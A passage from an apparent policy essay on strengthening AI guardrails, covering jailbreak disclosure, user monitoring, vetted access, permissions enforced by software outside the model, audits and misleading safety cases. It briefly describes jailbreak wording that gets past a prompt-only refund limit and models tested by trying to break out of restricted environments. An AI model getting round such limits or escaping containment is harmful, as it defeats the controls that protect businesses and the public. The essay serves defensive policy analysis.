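A company also can't fix a jailbreak it doesn't know about. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) write in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* that companies can usually fix jailbreaks once they learn of them, but researchers have no safe and reliable way to report them. They want AI companies to adopt something like the disclosure system that the cybersecurity field built decades ago. Gleave runs FAR.AI, whose researchers look for jailbreaks, so he knows the problem well and would benefit from a solution.

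The main drawback of monitoring is the loss of privacy. Somebody who tells a chatbot about an abusive partner may not expect an employee to read the conversation. Clifford points out that companies can report on broad patterns of misuse without having staff examine individuals' data. These reports help a company learn which tricks are spreading. But somebody probably has to read what a person wrote before the company bans them, or it will ban many people by mistake.

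### Verified access to risky functions

A model can't distinguish a vaccine researcher from an attacker who types the same question, but the company providing the model can check who is asking. GovAI recommends trusted-access programmes for vetted researchers as models become more useful to science. It also says that a company that relaxes the model's restrictions for these researchers should compensate with extra oversight.

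Most of the case for verifying users comes from how guardrails fail without it. If the company checked users' credentials, it could more easily refuse liars like those in Cisco Talos's logs and help honest users like the students whom models refused in Campbell and colleagues' study. Identity checks would also make it harder to spread a harmful project across unconnected accounts.

Verification offers less protection against stolen API keys, because anyone who steals a vetted laboratory's key might also get its extra permissions. The company would still have to watch for unusual requests, such as a virology laboratory's account suddenly asking about bank software.

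Some honest users would lose out, because a student, an independent researcher or a scientist in a poorer country may find it harder to qualify than an employee of a large drug company. The AI company would also hold records linking people's names to alarming questions, which a thief or a government might want. Limiting the checks to a few dangerous functions would reduce both problems, and people should not have to prove their identity to ask routine questions, such as how to use weedkiller.

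### Permissions enforced outside the model

An AI agent acts through other software, which can reject an action regardless of the model's output. Suppose the garden-supplies shop lets its chatbot issue refunds. A customer may find wording that gets around a $50 limit set only in the system prompt, but that wording won't get him a larger refund if the payment software rejects anything above $50. Amer and colleagues' proof about monitors that can stop any action covers limits of this kind.

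The limit works only if the software around the agent is secure and the rule covers the harm. A thief could still request a hundred refunds of $50, so the shop would need a daily limit too. The software can also fail. OpenAI concluded from the Hugging Face break-in that it shouldn't rely on isolation alone for highly capable models. The company now trains its frontier models without live internet access and has teams of its strongest models try to break out of the restricted environment.

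This security has required extra engineering work and significantly delayed OpenAI's research, according to Help Net Security, and many of the company's projects were still on hold in August 2026. A small business would face a milder version of the same tradeoff. An agent that asks for approval before every action saves little time, and an employee who approves a hundred actions a day may stop reading them. Permissions also don't stop a model from producing harmful text, which was all the GAO's investigators needed.

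### Which outside checks test guardrails

A company can decide for itself how to test its guardrails and what to publish, unless an outsider has the power to check. Governments and companies took several steps towards outside checks in 2026, but most of these steps don't require anyone to attack a guardrail.

The European Commission probably has the strongest legal power. Since August 2026, it has been able to enforce the EU's AI Act against developers of general-purpose models. The Act also lets the Commission run its own evaluations of a model, which could include jailbreak attempts.

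American states have concentrated on audits and disclosure. Illinois will require audits from 2028, by which time companies will probably have replaced today's models. An auditor can check whether a company followed its own safety plan without testing how the model responds to harmful requests, so the audits will reveal much about guardrails only if they include such tests. California's registry may help people find an auditor, but it involves no testing.

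Disclosure rules at least give outsiders public commitments to compare with a company's behaviour, which makes broken promises easier to spot. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework (2026), published in May, explains how the company's practices match California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, but OpenAI wrote the document itself.

The White House accord with AI companies is voluntary, so ignoring it would break no law. AI companies also pledged in September 2026 to accept embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside the company. These evaluators could learn more about guardrails than any outside tester if the company let them see its filters, its records of attacks and a version of the model without refusals. Their usefulness depends largely on that access and on whether they can publish bad results without the company's consent.

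OpenAI has also asked for binding rules. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, its chief global affairs officer, Lehane (2026), called for mandatory national safety requirements based on what models can do, and promised to keep supporting state laws until Congress acts. OpenAI would benefit if its less careful competitors had to spend more on safety. The public could benefit too, because attackers who fail with one company's chatbot can try a less careful competitor's.

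Congress will return to the subject in January 2027, when Senator Hassan plans to make AI risks and ways to improve safety the focus of one of her committee's first hearings, according to an Associated Press report carried by WFTV (2026). A hearing won't test a guardrail either, but Hassan could ask the GAO for another covert test that gives every chatbot the same scenarios and includes a group of people who plan without a chatbot. That would answer two of Anthropic's main objections to the first test.

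### Whether safety cases can mislead

The main objection to these proposals is that audits and safety cases can also create false confidence. A long document full of formulas may wrongly reassure an official, just as a model's refusal can wrongly reassure a user.

This has happened in the industries that AI researchers want to learn from. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Engineers had recently completed a safety case for the aircraft. *The Nimrod Review* (2009), Charles Haddon-Cave's official inquiry, found that they had missed the key dangers, partly because the people involved assumed that an aircraft with 30 years of service was safe anyway.

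An AI company could easily make the same mistake, because it writes the argument, picks the experts and chooses the numbers for a product it wants to sell. In the worked example, an honest analyst could conclude that stronger guardrails prevent nine attacks or none, so an analyst under pressure to launch could choose whichever answer suits the company.

A small error can have the same effect. In the paper by Clymer and colleagues, the formula for the risk in a world without the assistant uses the success rates for the unguarded assistant, which seems to be a misprint. A company that copied the formula as printed would never find that its guarded assistant added any risk, however bad the guardrails were.

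But readers can catch that error because the researchers published the formula and defined its terms. A written safety case at least lets critics challenge a particular assumption. A company that releases a model without one still believes the model is safe enough, but outsiders can't see what that belief depends on.

Some precautions make it harder for a company to fool itself. Clymer and colleagues want red-teamers to earn more when they succeed and to own no shares in the developer. They also think developers should keep revising a safety case rather than treat it as a one-time certificate. A company can also set its limits before it sees the results, as Amazon did in its uplift trial.

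Outsiders should then test the safety case against the real product. If it predicts that a novice will need a month to get past the guardrails, but several do it in an afternoon, the company should restrict access until it knows why the prediction was wrong.
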